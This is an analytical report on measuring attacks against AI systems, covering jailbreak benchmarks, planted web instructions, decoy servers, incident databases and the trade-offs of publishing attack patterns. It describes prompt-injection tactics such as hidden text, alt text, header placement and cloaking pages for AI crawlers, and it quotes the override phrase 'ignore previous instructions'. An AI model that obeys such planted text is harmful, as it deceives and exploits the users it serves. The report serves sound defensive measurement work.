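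The update raised the scores of many harmless prompts, so more of them passed the fixed threshold. A common test would have missed this because it checks whether attacks still score higher than harmless prompts, and that ranking hardly changed. Operators can correct the problem without labelling new attacks by choosing a new threshold from stored or fresh harmless prompts. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim reported this remedy in full, it brought the false positive rate back to its target.

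Updating a detector to catch a new attack can weaken its protection against old ones. Tehabsim and colleagues studied a detector that compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. They replaced 200 of the malicious references with examples resembling one type of jailbreak that the detector often missed. On the model Llama-3, detection of that type rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for eleven other types fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of the targeted type fell from 44% to 32%, and the average for the others fell from 47% to under 10%.

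Sangfor guards against such losses by training each version from scratch on examples of all the threats it has collected. It also tests each new version on the earlier threats, and does not release it if its F1 score on any of them has fallen by more than five points.

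## What the records can say about trends

A detector can go out of date because attackers change their methods, even if they attack no more often. To find out whether attacks are becoming more frequent, somebody has to repeat the same measurement. Google did this with its search for planted instructions and found a 32% rise in its "malicious" category between November 2025 and February 2026. It takes this as a sign of growing interest among attackers. Four such rises would triple the number within a year. But without counts, readers can't tell whether the number went from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

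### Is 32% a real increase?

Common Crawl's monthly editions contain between 2 and 3 billion pages, according to Google. As an invented example, suppose a researcher finds 100 malicious instructions in an edition of 2.0 billion pages and 132 in a later edition of 2.64 billion. The count has risen by 32%, but the rate is 50 per billion pages both times. Google may have adjusted for the size of the editions, but it doesn't say so.

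Dividing by the number of pages only partly solves the problem, because the mix of pages can change too. An edition that covered more of the moderately popular websites, where Khodayari and colleagues found the highest rates, would show an increase even if nobody had planted anything new.

Small counts also vary by chance. Suppose that two editions are the same size and that website owners plant instructions independently of each other. The typical chance difference between the two counts is then about the square root of their sum. For a rise from 25 to 33, that is the square root of 58, or about 7.6, so a rise of 8 is ordinary. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large, up or down, would occur about 36% of the time.

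A rise from 100 to 132 is also 32%, but it is about twice the typical chance difference of 15.2. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. Researchers often treat anything below 5% as evidence of a real change, so this is a borderline case.

Google's true numbers may well be small. Its malicious category covers theft and destruction, which Khodayari and colleagues found on at most 34 hosts. The two teams used different phrases and definitions, so the comparison is rough, but a few dozen websites could account for the whole category.

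Website owners also plant instructions in batches. If each owner in the second illustration had put the same line on ten pages, the rise from 100 instructions to 132 would represent an increase from 10 owners to about 13, which is hardly a trend.

But the calculation can be too cautious if many instructions appear in both scans. If 80 of the first 100 were still there in February, 20 would have gone and 52 would be new, and chance would very rarely produce such a large imbalance. Google could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing how many malicious instructions appeared, how many disappeared, and on how many websites.

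Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's figure as a sign that planted instructions in general may have become more common since their own scan of October 2025, but the figure is too narrow to show that. Damaging commands and attempts at theft make up only about 1% of the instructions the team collected, so a 32% rise in them is little evidence of a change in the requests for random numbers or the notices to scrapers.

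### How old the instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues also checked older versions of the 9,676 affected pages from Common Crawl. In the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, they looked for copies of each page from 3, 6 and 12 months before October 2025, within a week either way. They searched these copies for planted instructions using the same method as before. The last column of the table counts pages without an old copy as having had no instruction at the time.

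| Time before October 2025 | Pages with a copy | Copies that already had an instruction | Share of copies | Share of all 9,676 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 | 93.1% | 88.9% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 | 77.3% | 71.1% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 | 65.8% | 58.6% |

The researchers conclude that planted instructions are "highly durable". Most of the missing pages were new or short-lived, so leaving them out makes the instructions look somewhat older than they are. But even in the most cautious column, well over half of the pages carried an instruction a year earlier.

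But these are percentages of pages, and a few owners control many of the pages. The requests for a story appear on 1,463 pages, all on two hosts. The 12-month figure could change by as much as 15 percentage points depending on whether the two owners added those requests 11 or 13 months before the scan.

The table lists 5,672 affected pages in October 2024 and 9,676 a year later, but it doesn't measure growth, because the researchers looked up only pages that had an instruction in October 2025. A page whose owner deleted the instruction in the summer of 2025 isn't in the table. The table could look the same even if owners had removed as many instructions as they added, leaving the total unchanged. To measure growth, somebody would have to search the October 2024 edition from scratch.

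The researchers found much more turnover when they looked forward in time. When they visited the pages in January 2026, they could not find 1,583 (34%) of the 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements. Some had been in job advertisements or other listings that had since closed, and some in forms that had changed.

Other instructions that seemed to have gone may still have been there, because a website can recognise an automated browser and send it a different version of the page. The researchers therefore reloaded pages in an ordinary browser and checked them by hand. This should expose a site that hides its instruction from automated browsers, but not one that shows it only to known crawlers, so the 34% is an upper limit on the share that had really gone.

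The two checks gave different shares, probably because the researchers counted different things. Some 93% of the pages already had an instruction three months before the scan, but the researchers found only about two-thirds of the instructions in page elements three months after it. If the total number were stable, the two shares should be the same, because each is based on the items present on both dates. In the earlier check, the researchers included headers and structured data, which owners have little reason to edit, and counted a page if it contained any instruction. In the later check, they followed individual sentences in the part of a page that changes most often.

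### Why one scan favours the survivors

A scan of the web on one date finds the instructions present that day. An instruction that stays up for eight years is much more likely to be found than one that stays up for a month. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling.

If each month people plant 100 instructions that last one month and one that lasts 100 months, then after 100 months a scan on any day will find 100 of each kind. Half of the instructions found will be long-lived, although fewer than 1% of those planted were. About 88 of the 200, or 44%, will already have been there a year earlier.

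Most instructions on the web could therefore disappear within weeks, even though 65.8% of the archived pages had one a year before. To learn how long a typical instruction lasts, researchers have to find new ones as they appear and follow each until it disappears.

This bias probably makes criminals look rarer than they are. Someone who runs a fraudulent shop for a weekend may take it down before the archive's crawler arrives, while a line against scrapers that a blogger adds to his server's settings can stay there for years.

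A change in how long instructions stay up can also produce a false trend. In the imaginary web above, a scan finds 200 instructions. If people start planting 200 short-lived ones each month instead of 100, the scan will find 300. It will also find 300 if they still plant 100 a month but leave them up for two months instead of one. Google's 32% could partly reflect slower removal too. Frequent scans could distinguish more planting from slower removal by showing how many instructions were new each time.

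### Counts that depend on who is counting

Catalogues grow when editors add entries, and ATLAS grew by about half in the eight months to May 2026 with organised help from companies. An entry's date shows when somebody wrote it, which may be years after the first attack. A chart based on each technique's first known use would show trends better, but it would nearly always undercount the most recent year because editors would still be adding that year's techniques.

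The number of jailbreaks reported depends on how easy companies make it to report them. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report a jailbreak, and both pay bounties for jailbreaks that produce answers that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a third company opened such a programme, the industry's total would probably jump soon afterwards. News coverage can also increase the total, since a widely discussed jailbreak encourages people to look for others and to report those they had ignored.

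Counting only serious reports would reduce this effect, but it requires an agreed measure of seriousness. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of a framework for grading jailbreaks of a model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. If developers adopted it, a surge of trivial reports would no longer look like an increase in danger. But they would have to grade their old reports by the same rules before comparing 2027 with 2025, and a bounty could still increase the number of serious reports.

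### Success rates from different tests

A falling success rate would be good evidence of better safeguards if every test counted success in the same way. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They judged the answers by three methods. Phrase matching counts any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers scores the risk of each answer. A language model uses written criteria to judge whether the answer is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

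| Kind of jailbreak | Phrase matching | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Asking for a story within a story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation is the most effective jailbreak in the study when answers are scored by phrase matching and the least effective when they are scored by the language model. The researchers reviewed one model's final answers and found that 31 out of 50 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. The other rows don't follow the same pattern, so no scoring method is consistently the strictest. The researchers had no independent human labels for the answers, so the table can't show which method is most accurate.

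A laboratory that switched from phrase matching to a language model between two yearly tests would see its average fall from 68.3% to 26.8%. The laboratory might then report a large improvement even though neither the models nor the attacks had changed.

The number of attempts a test allows can make as much difference. If a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, its chance of working at least once in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Testers would therefore rate the same jailbreak nearly useless if they allowed one attempt but a serious threat if they allowed 90.

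Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed in this way. On one model, a method that keeps rewording the request beat the story-within-a-story method by 32 percentage points, but it had up to 25 answers in which to succeed and the story method had only one. When both had up to five, the story method led by 50 points. The researchers had also reduced the number of separate searches for the rewording method, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

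They even got high success rates without a jailbreak, by sending the 50 original requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, 100 times each at a common temperature setting. The success rate was 100% when judged by phrase matching and 50% when judged by the language model used for scoring, though some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject.

These differences rule out many comparisons between published studies. For example, the 68.5% that Shen and colleagues measured in 2023 and the 2.0% that Gasmi and colleagues measured in 2025 come from different prompts, models and definitions of success. Models have probably become harder to jailbreak since 2023, but these figures can't show by how much.

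### What a sound series would need

A useful series keeps its method fixed, including the search phrases, the rules for classifying a match and the unit of counting. Each result needs a published count and a denominator, such as the number of pages searched, so that readers can work out how much of a change might be due to chance. The series should report the number of websites as well as the number of instructions.

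A method can't stay fixed forever, because attackers adopt new wording and an old list of phrases will gradually miss more of it. The solution is to search the old data again whenever the method changes. Suppose the original list finds 100 instructions in one year's archive and a longer list finds 140 in the next year's, so the growth appears to be 40%. If the longer list finds 110 in the first archive, the growth was really 27%. Similarly, a laboratory that changes its judge can save the old answers and score them again with the new one.

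Web archives such as Common Crawl are well suited to studying trends because they keep earlier editions. The operators of a decoy server can apply a new detection rule to stored requests, but they can't learn what earlier visitors would have done with a feature the decoy didn't have yet.

No published series seems to meet all these requirements. Google's comes closest for planted instructions, because it ran its scan on several editions. The series would be much more useful if Google published a count and the number of pages for each edition. Khodayari and colleagues provide both, but only for October 2025, and their search of older copies is not a second scan. Repeating their four-week search every month would take a lot of resources, but repeating it every year looks feasible.

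### How much effort it takes to break a safeguard

Testers can also track how hard it is to jailbreak the best models. They decide what to attack and when, so their results don't depend on who happens to report a jailbreak, but the results don't show how often people attack these models.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second. The UK government presented this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

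Two systems are very few to support such a claim. If both were equally secure and an expert had the same small chance of success in every minute of searching, one search would still take at least 42 times as long as the other in about one comparison out of 21. Luck is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation.

The experts broke the first system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the second. The second system's developer, possibly the same developer at a later date, had evidently blocked the public attack. That is progress, but the ratio would have been smaller if the experts had also had to invent an attack for the first system.

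In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the team that measures the time needed to break a model, calls it "a pretty rough metric". In his examples, it varies widely among models available at the same time. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Between developers, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to around 5 hours. Comparing an unsuitable pair of these times could easily make the differences look like a trend.

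Davies adds that his team has become better at attacking, so seven hours of work by the later team may equal more than seven hours by the earlier one. If so, the ratio understates the improvement. Better tools can have a similar effect. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes the team using its own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts after the chatbot had refused a direct request. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a computer does most of the searching, hours of expert time no longer measure all the effort an attack takes.

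The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and the institute did not find that safeguards improve automatically as models become more capable. It attributes the progress mainly to the money and work companies put into defences, so if a developer put less into defending its next model, that model could be less resistant than the last.

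More recent figures do not extend the original comparison. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in 2026. That jailbreak covered malicious hacking requests, including multi-step agent tasks, while the earlier seven-hour figure came from a biology test, so the two times do not show that safeguards weakened. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation. As of late November 2026, the institute's blog listed no second trends report.

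*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the non-profit FAR.AI measures cost in dollars and tests several models under the same conditions. FAR.AI used more than 60 publicly documented techniques to assemble 1,000 attacks at random and another 500 with expert guidance, then ran them against four leading models on subjects such as chemical weapons and hacking. It calls an attack universal if the attack succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area.

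| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The two models that resisted every attack come from Anthropic and OpenAI, the same companies that AI Frontiers credits with a clear way to report jailbreaks. Counting reports could therefore rank the four models in almost the reverse order. (Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, is also one of the writers of the AI Frontiers article.)

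A model with a zero in the table may still have a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI used known techniques and calls its standard a minimum. The British institute's experts, by contrast, can invent attacks, and they found several for GPT-5.6 before its release. OpenAI says it fixed those particular attacks, and the fixes may also have helped the released model in FAR.AI's test.

FAR.AI has published only one round, so there is no trend yet. It could track one by running the same 1,500 attacks on each new generation of models. But developers can train their models to resist published techniques, and a model might pass the old test while remaining easy to break in other ways. Running a new set of attacks alongside the old one would reveal this. FAR.AI should also report how many prompts each search took, because a dollar figure will fall if a developer charges less for its model.

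## Which attacks the records miss

Repeating a measurement in the same way makes results from two years comparable, but it also repeats the method's gaps. Each method misses particular kinds of attack, which creates coverage bias, a systematic difference between the attacks a method records and the attacks that occur. This bias can distort percentages as well as counts. If a web scan instead missed half of all planted instructions at random, researchers could double the count, and their percentages would still be about right.

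### Logins, inboxes and company logs

Khodayari and colleagues warn that Common Crawl may underrepresent pages that require a login, such as social media feeds. AI agents often do personal tasks on such pages. A public archive also leaves out private emails, such as the price list that a stranger sent to the kettle shop. Someone who wants a particular company's data has good reason to email that company directly, so attempts to steal data may be much more common in inboxes than on public pages, where the scan found only 13. Outsiders can't check this because they can't search other people's email.

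People who collect jailbreaks have a similar problem with private chats. Piet and colleagues left out jailbreaks that work for only one request, partly because they believe most jailbreaks seen so far are universal. But people share prompts that others can use, and someone who invents a story to get one particular answer from a chatbot has little reason to post it. Collections made from public posts would therefore contain few such prompts even if they were common.

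Developers' logs are the fullest record of direct attacks. Every jailbreak typed into a hosted chatbot reaches the developer's servers, including failed attempts and those that nobody posts online. Piet and colleagues write that user traffic would be the most accurate test of a detector, but that privacy restrictions prevent its use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that outsiders can't hold developers accountable for incidents recorded only in internal reports.

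A single company statement can greatly change a count. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of mostly news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, with the 12 representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Nine of the 12 described individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all the estimated cases came from the other three, one of which relied on an OpenAI statement about its users. These conversations were not attacks, but a similar statement about jailbreaks could make counts based on forum posts look just as small by comparison.

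Developers' logs also miss some attacks. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer never receives their prompts. Attacks that do reach the logs aren't labelled, so a developer usually needs a detector to find them, and those the detector misses stay in the log as ordinary conversations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in an index of AI incidents, warns that such figures depend on how much a company invests in detection. A company that searches harder may report more attacks even if the number of attacks hasn't changed.

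### Searching for familiar phrases

Because Khodayari and colleagues based their search phrases on published attacks, their scan mainly found attacks that resemble the published ones.

The researchers report that 99% of the instructions they found directly override the AI's task, and call this technique "nearly universal". But many of their search phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", are themselves overrides, so any planted instruction that contains one will count as an override. The finding is therefore partly built into the search, though not entirely, because the list also included phrases for changing a model's role or extracting hidden information. The search also can't show how many planted instructions contain none of these phrases.

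The search would probably have missed the kettle seller's hidden line, for example, because the line doesn't mention earlier instructions. A subtler seller could hide a false claim that every expert recommends the kettle. That might influence an assistant just as well, although it contains no command.

Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their results as a lower bound. They advise defenders to look for override patterns first, which is reasonable because such patterns are easy to recognise. But a filter for overrides would work best on the attacks that the search could already find, so the 99% figure doesn't mean that it would stop 99% of attacks.

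A broader search would be difficult because planted instructions are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless pages would produce about 1.2 million false alarms in 1.2 billion pages, compared with the 9,676 affected pages the researchers confirmed. Reading random pages would be even less practical, because at eight affected pages per million, reviewers would have to read more than a million pages to find ten.

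Searching by position instead of wording would be more practical. Khodayari and colleagues suggest starting with headers that have names such as "X-AI" and with text hidden from human visitors. Reviewers could read a random sample of text from these places, whatever its wording, and count the instructions that the phrase list would have missed.

### Other languages, pictures and selected visitors

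The phrase search may also miss disguised text and instructions in other languages. The fraudulent advertisement that Unit 42 found used both. Visitors to the Ollure decoys wrote prompts in at least eight languages, including Chinese, Russian, Slovak and Indonesian, according to Elzer and colleagues. Decoys can record these prompts because they store whatever arrives.

The web scan found an instruction in an image's alt text, the written description that a page supplies for people who can't see the image, but it would have missed the same words drawn in the image itself. This matters for agents that work from screenshots, and Khodayari and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration of screenshots containing instructions that people couldn't see. A text search would also miss an instruction spoken in a podcast, even though an assistant that transcribed the episode would receive it. Khodayari and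 colleagues say it remains an open question how many attacks are missed in these ways.

A website can also show an instruction only to certain visitors, a practice called cloaking. Programs usually give a name when they request a page, so the kettle shop's owner could send the hidden line to visitors that give the name of one AI assistant and a clean page to everyone else. The archive would then store the clean page, and a suspicious shopper who read the page's source code would find nothing wrong.

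Researchers could look for cloaking by requesting a sample of pages twice, once as an ordinary browser and once under an AI agent's name, and comparing the text. This would expose sites that identify agents by name. But a site can also recognise an agent by its network address, which an outsider can't easily imitate, so the agent's developer would have to run the test to catch those sites.

A scan for known phrases can miss attackers who use disguises or cloaking, and they take more trouble than those who paste a well-known phrase into a page. The scan therefore probably makes attackers look more careless than they are.

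### Attacks that nobody reports

An incident database starts from harm that somebody noticed. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and an entry in a public database. Applied to the shopper who paid twice the going price for a kettle, they are:

1. She notices the harm.
2. She recognises that an AI system was responsible.
3. Somebody makes a record, and it survives.
4. The record reaches someone who reports it.
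5. The database picks up the report.
6. The event fits the database's definition of an incident.

Her case would probably fail at the second step. Even if 80% of cases got through each of the six steps, only 26% would reach the database. If half got through each step, fewer than 2% would. The true rates are unknown and must vary widely. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can go viral within hours, but a credit-scoring system that treats some neighbourhoods unfairly may never make the news.

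The records also miss failed attacks. Mengesha and colleagues write that "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported". They tried to establish trends for two kinds of deliberate harm, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, but concluded that the available data didn't allow it.

Most research on reporting bias concerns AI incidents in general. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes typical AIID entries as ranging from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams, neither of which is an attack on an AI system. But attacks on AI reach these databases through the same news outlets and volunteers, so similar biases are likely to affect which attacks are recorded.

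A small group of people supplies most of the AIID's reports. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors had made 4,932, or 84%. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active were current or former editors. If a few of them had less free time one year, the number of recorded incidents could fall.

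The databases also depend heavily on English-language sources. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), AIAAIC, another public database, assigned 46.9% of its incidents to the United States, 6.5% to the United Kingdom and 5.9% to China. Some of this difference may be real, since American companies make many of the most widely used systems. But *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that relying on the media overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, adds that such records favour sudden, alarming events over harm that builds up slowly.

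Media attention can distort trends in both directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. The first theft through a new kind of prompt injection might make headlines worldwide, but the hundredth probably wouldn't, so recorded incidents could fall just as the attack became common.

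Two databases can also give very different totals for the same period. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, while a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held 9,218. Both rely mainly on news reports. The OECD's software groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so it may count a later article about an old event as a new incident.

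### Estimating the unseen from overlap

Capture–recapture, the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, can also show how much two separate searches have missed. Suppose one team finds 100 websites with planted instructions and another finds 80, 20 of which are also on the first list. The first team found a quarter of the second team's websites, so it probably found about a quarter of all websites with planted instructions. That puts the total at about 400. The teams have found 160 between them, so about 240 are missing from both lists.

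The method works only if appearing on one list doesn't change a website's chance of appearing on the other. If both teams had searched for the same phrases, the overlap might have been 60 instead of 20. The estimated total would then be 133, and the records would look almost complete. Comparing Google's scan with that of Khodayari and colleagues would have this problem, because both teams searched Common Crawl for known attack phrases. Comparing the AIID with the OECD's monitor would have it too, since they probably share many news sources.

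Aviation researchers had an extreme version of this problem. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a plan to estimate how many air accidents were missing by comparing a new dataset with two international lists. The researchers dropped the plan because the new dataset already included both lists. Overlap that comes from copying gives no information about accidents missing from all three, and no statistical adjustment can fix this.

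When the sources are separate, the method can give useful ranges. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used overlapping reports to estimate that official and other records captured 62% to 81% of deaths and 53% to 72% of fatal incidents. The model allows for conditions that affect several sources at once, such as bad weather, but the researchers warn that some dependence between sources may remain.

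### How many addresses Ollure missed

Ollure's four decoys provide suitable data because each kept its own record of visitors. Elzer and colleagues report that 65.38% of the 2,793 addresses reached only one decoy and 8.27% reached all four. The totals for each decoy (717, 866, 1,411 and 1,423 addresses) determine how many of the remaining addresses reached two decoys and how many reached three.

| Decoys reached | Addresses |
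|---|---|
| One | 1,826 |
| Two | 541 |
| Three | 195 |
| All four | 231 |

Elzer and colleagues don't estimate how many addresses reached none, but their counts are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose every address had the same chance, p, of reaching each decoy. The share reaching none would be (1 − p)⁴, the share reaching exactly one would be 4p(1 − p)³, and the share reaching exactly two would be 6p²(1 − p)². Combining these expressions removes p:

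addresses reaching none = 3/8 × (addresses reaching one)² / (addresses reaching two)

For Ollure, this gives 3/8 × 1,826² / 541, or about 2,300 unseen addresses. With the 2,793 that the decoys recorded, the total is about 5,100. Even if all 736 addresses in the middle two rows had reached exactly two decoys, the total would be about 4,490.

Addresses don't all have the same chance of reaching a decoy. If they did, about four would have reached all four decoys, instead of 231. But the statistician Anne Chao showed that when the chances differ, the formula gives a lower bound, because addresses with a low chance of reaching any decoy are especially likely to go unseen. So the decoys probably missed at least 45% of the addresses that might have reached them.

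This bound depends on an assumption that may be wrong. An attacker could divide a list of servers among many addresses so that no two contact the same server. Most of these addresses would then reach at most one decoy, so the formula would overestimate the number of unseen addresses. Elzer and colleagues think some visitors may have divided the work, since only 1,072 addresses requested the server's front page. Visitors using the other addresses may have skipped it because they already knew what was there from another address or a search engine.

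The estimate also counts addresses rather than attackers, and includes harmless scanners such as Shodan. It covers only addresses with some chance of reaching a decoy in one of the two networks, so it leaves out people who attack only a particular company's assistant.

### Ways to narrow the gaps

Using several methods at once helps because they miss different attacks. The table shows which records could contain five kinds of attack.

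| Attack | Forum collection | Web scan | Decoy server | Logs of the developer or operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a hosted chatbot | If someone posts it | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Jailbreak of a downloaded model | If someone posts it | No | Rarely | No |
| Instruction on a public web page | No | If the wording is familiar | No | If an assistant reads the page |
| Instruction in a private email | No | No | No | If an assistant reads the email |
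| Automated attack on an open model server | No | No | Yes | If the owner keeps logs |

Even combined, public methods can't replace developers' logs as a record of attacks by email. Developers could let trusted outsiders audit a random sample of these logs. The auditors would draw the sample themselves so that the developer couldn't choose flattering cases. They would work on the developer's premises under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the rates they found.

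The most useful sample would come from conversations that the company's detector had passed as harmless. If auditors read 3,000 of these and found no attacks, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contained one. On a service with a million conversations a day, the detector could still be missing almost 1,000 attacks daily. For a precise estimate, the auditors would have to read far more of these strangers' private conversations. Removing names beforehand would reduce the intrusion but not eliminate it, because people reveal a lot about themselves in what they type.

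Compulsory reporting would avoid some of the media's biases. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate its value with self-driving cars, whose makers must report certain crashes to the US government. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the researchers estimate that the distance driven more than tripled, so the rate per mile fell.

Reporting laws specific to AI are narrower. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but no authority has to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few developers and the most serious events, and it also doesn't require public disclosure. Neither law would produce a count of ordinary jailbreaks or failed prompt injections.

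Publishing the search rules takes less work than an audit and lets others measure what a scan misses. If an email provider found 50 planted instructions in its logs and a published phrase search matched only 30 of them, the search would have missed 40% of that sample. Khodayari and colleagues have released the instructions they found, their labels and their scripts. They withheld the web addresses to protect the sites' owners, but researchers can apply for access to the full data. A second team with that access could calculate how much its own list of websites overlaps with theirs.

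## How attackers respond when patterns are published

When researchers publish their search rules and examples, other teams can find what a scan missed, but attackers can read the same material. If the kettle seller finds his hidden line in a public collection, he knows that filters may soon recognise it, and a rival who had never thought of the trick can copy it. Whether publication prevents more attacks than it causes depends on how many people react in each of these ways and how quickly operators of AI systems use the information.

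### The arguments for and against

Security specialists were arguing about whether to publish software flaws long before language models. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, write that one side wanted full and instant disclosure, whether or not a patch was available. The usual reason is that capable attackers already know about the flaws, so secrecy mainly keeps defenders ignorant. Publication also gives slow companies a reason to fix flaws sooner.

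Some jailbreak writers act as if publication helps defenders. One Discord group asked its readers not to share a jailbreak publicly because it expected wider publication to help the people trying to block it.

Opponents of publication point out that most potential attackers are not experts, and that copying a published attack takes none of the skill or time needed to find a new one. Anyone can paste a published prompt into a chatbot within minutes, but an operator needs longer to respond because it has to write, test and release a rule.

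Both sides can be right about the same attack. A few skilled people may use it before publication and many imitators afterwards, so evidence that some attackers already knew about it doesn't show how many others will start using it.

### From phrases to techniques

In 2013, the security analyst David Bianco published the "pyramid of pain", which ranks indicators of an attack by how much trouble attackers have once defenders can recognise each one. File fingerprints are at the bottom, because changing one character of a file gives it a new fingerprint. The next levels up are network addresses, domain names, traces left on a machine or network, and tools. The attacker's methods are at the top, because replacing them means learning to work differently.

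The table applies the same idea to the kettle seller.

| What a published record reveals | How the seller can respond |
|---|---|
| The exact sentence | Reword it |
| The hiding place (white text on a white background) | Move the sentence to an image description or a header |
| The technique (a page that gives orders to the AI reading it) | Replace the order with a false claim, such as that experts prefer this kettle |
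| The weakness (an assistant that believes what shops write about their own goods) | Get the praise onto other people's websites |

Each response takes more effort than the one above it, but the entries lower in the table are harder to turn into a detector. A filter for the exact sentence will almost never block an innocent page, but a filter for any text that gives orders to an AI will flag security articles and polite notices to scrapers.

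The exact prompt is the most useful part of the record for a new attacker because using it requires no skill. An attacker who has only a description of the technique still has to write and test a prompt. This is a reason to publish descriptions of techniques more freely than working prompts.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how these effects combine. Its numbers are invented. Suppose that 100 attacks using a certain pattern would have succeeded in a month if nobody had published it. After publication, four quantities matter:

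- d is the share of attacks in the published wording that meet a deployed detector, which stops them.
- r is the share of the original 100 attacks that their authors reword.
- e is the share of reworded attacks that get through.
- n is the number of additional attacks by newcomers who copy the published pattern.

The number of successful attacks is then:

100(1 − r)(1 − d) + 100re + n(1 − d)

The table uses r = 0.2, e = 0.9 and n = 30, and compares quick adoption of the detector with slow adoption.

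| Successful attacks | Detector meets 60% (d = 0.6) | Detector meets 10% (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original attackers, same wording | 32 | 72 |
| Original attackers, new wording | 18 | 18 |
| Newcomers | 12 | 27 |
| Total | 62 | 117 |

Publication prevents 38 attacks in the first case and causes 17 additional attacks in the second. Attackers behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many operators installed the detector. With these numbers, the total falls below 100 once about 25% of attacks encounter the detector.

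Slow adoption of a detector does most of its harm early. If only 10% of attacks encountered the detector in the first two months and 60% did after that, publication would cause 34 extra successful attacks in those two months, and the third month would make up for them. But imitators may well arrive soon after a pattern is published. If 300 came in the first month instead of 30, 360 attacks would succeed that month. Even if 60% of attacks encountered the detector, 170 would succeed, and about 78% would have to encounter it to bring the total back to 100.

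Detecting a technique instead of a phrase helps more when more attackers adapt. Suppose a broader detector reduces e from 0.9 to 0.5. At d = 0.6, the total falls from 62 to 54 if a fifth of the attackers reword their attacks, and from 92 to 60 if four-fifths do. A phrase filter may therefore be enough against people who paste what they find, but it does little against people who keep trying.

The model counts all attacks equally, so it can't show whether preventing 38 pranks is worth enabling one theft. It also assumes that nobody would find and deploy a detector without publication. A company can sometimes do this from its own logs, and publication then adds less protection than the table suggests.

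### Published prompts that few people seem to use

Google searched the web and reports that it did not find significant use of advanced attacks, such as the prompts for stealing data that security researchers published in 2025. It concludes that attackers have not yet used this research on a large scale. In the model, n would be close to zero for these prompts, at least on public websites.

Google's explanation is that attackers weigh the effort of an attack against its likely benefit. Planted instructions used to seem exotic and difficult, and an AI system that obeyed one often failed to carry out the harmful action. Google expects this to change as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate more of their work. If so, prompts that nobody bothered to copy in 2025 could become worth copying even if nothing new is published.

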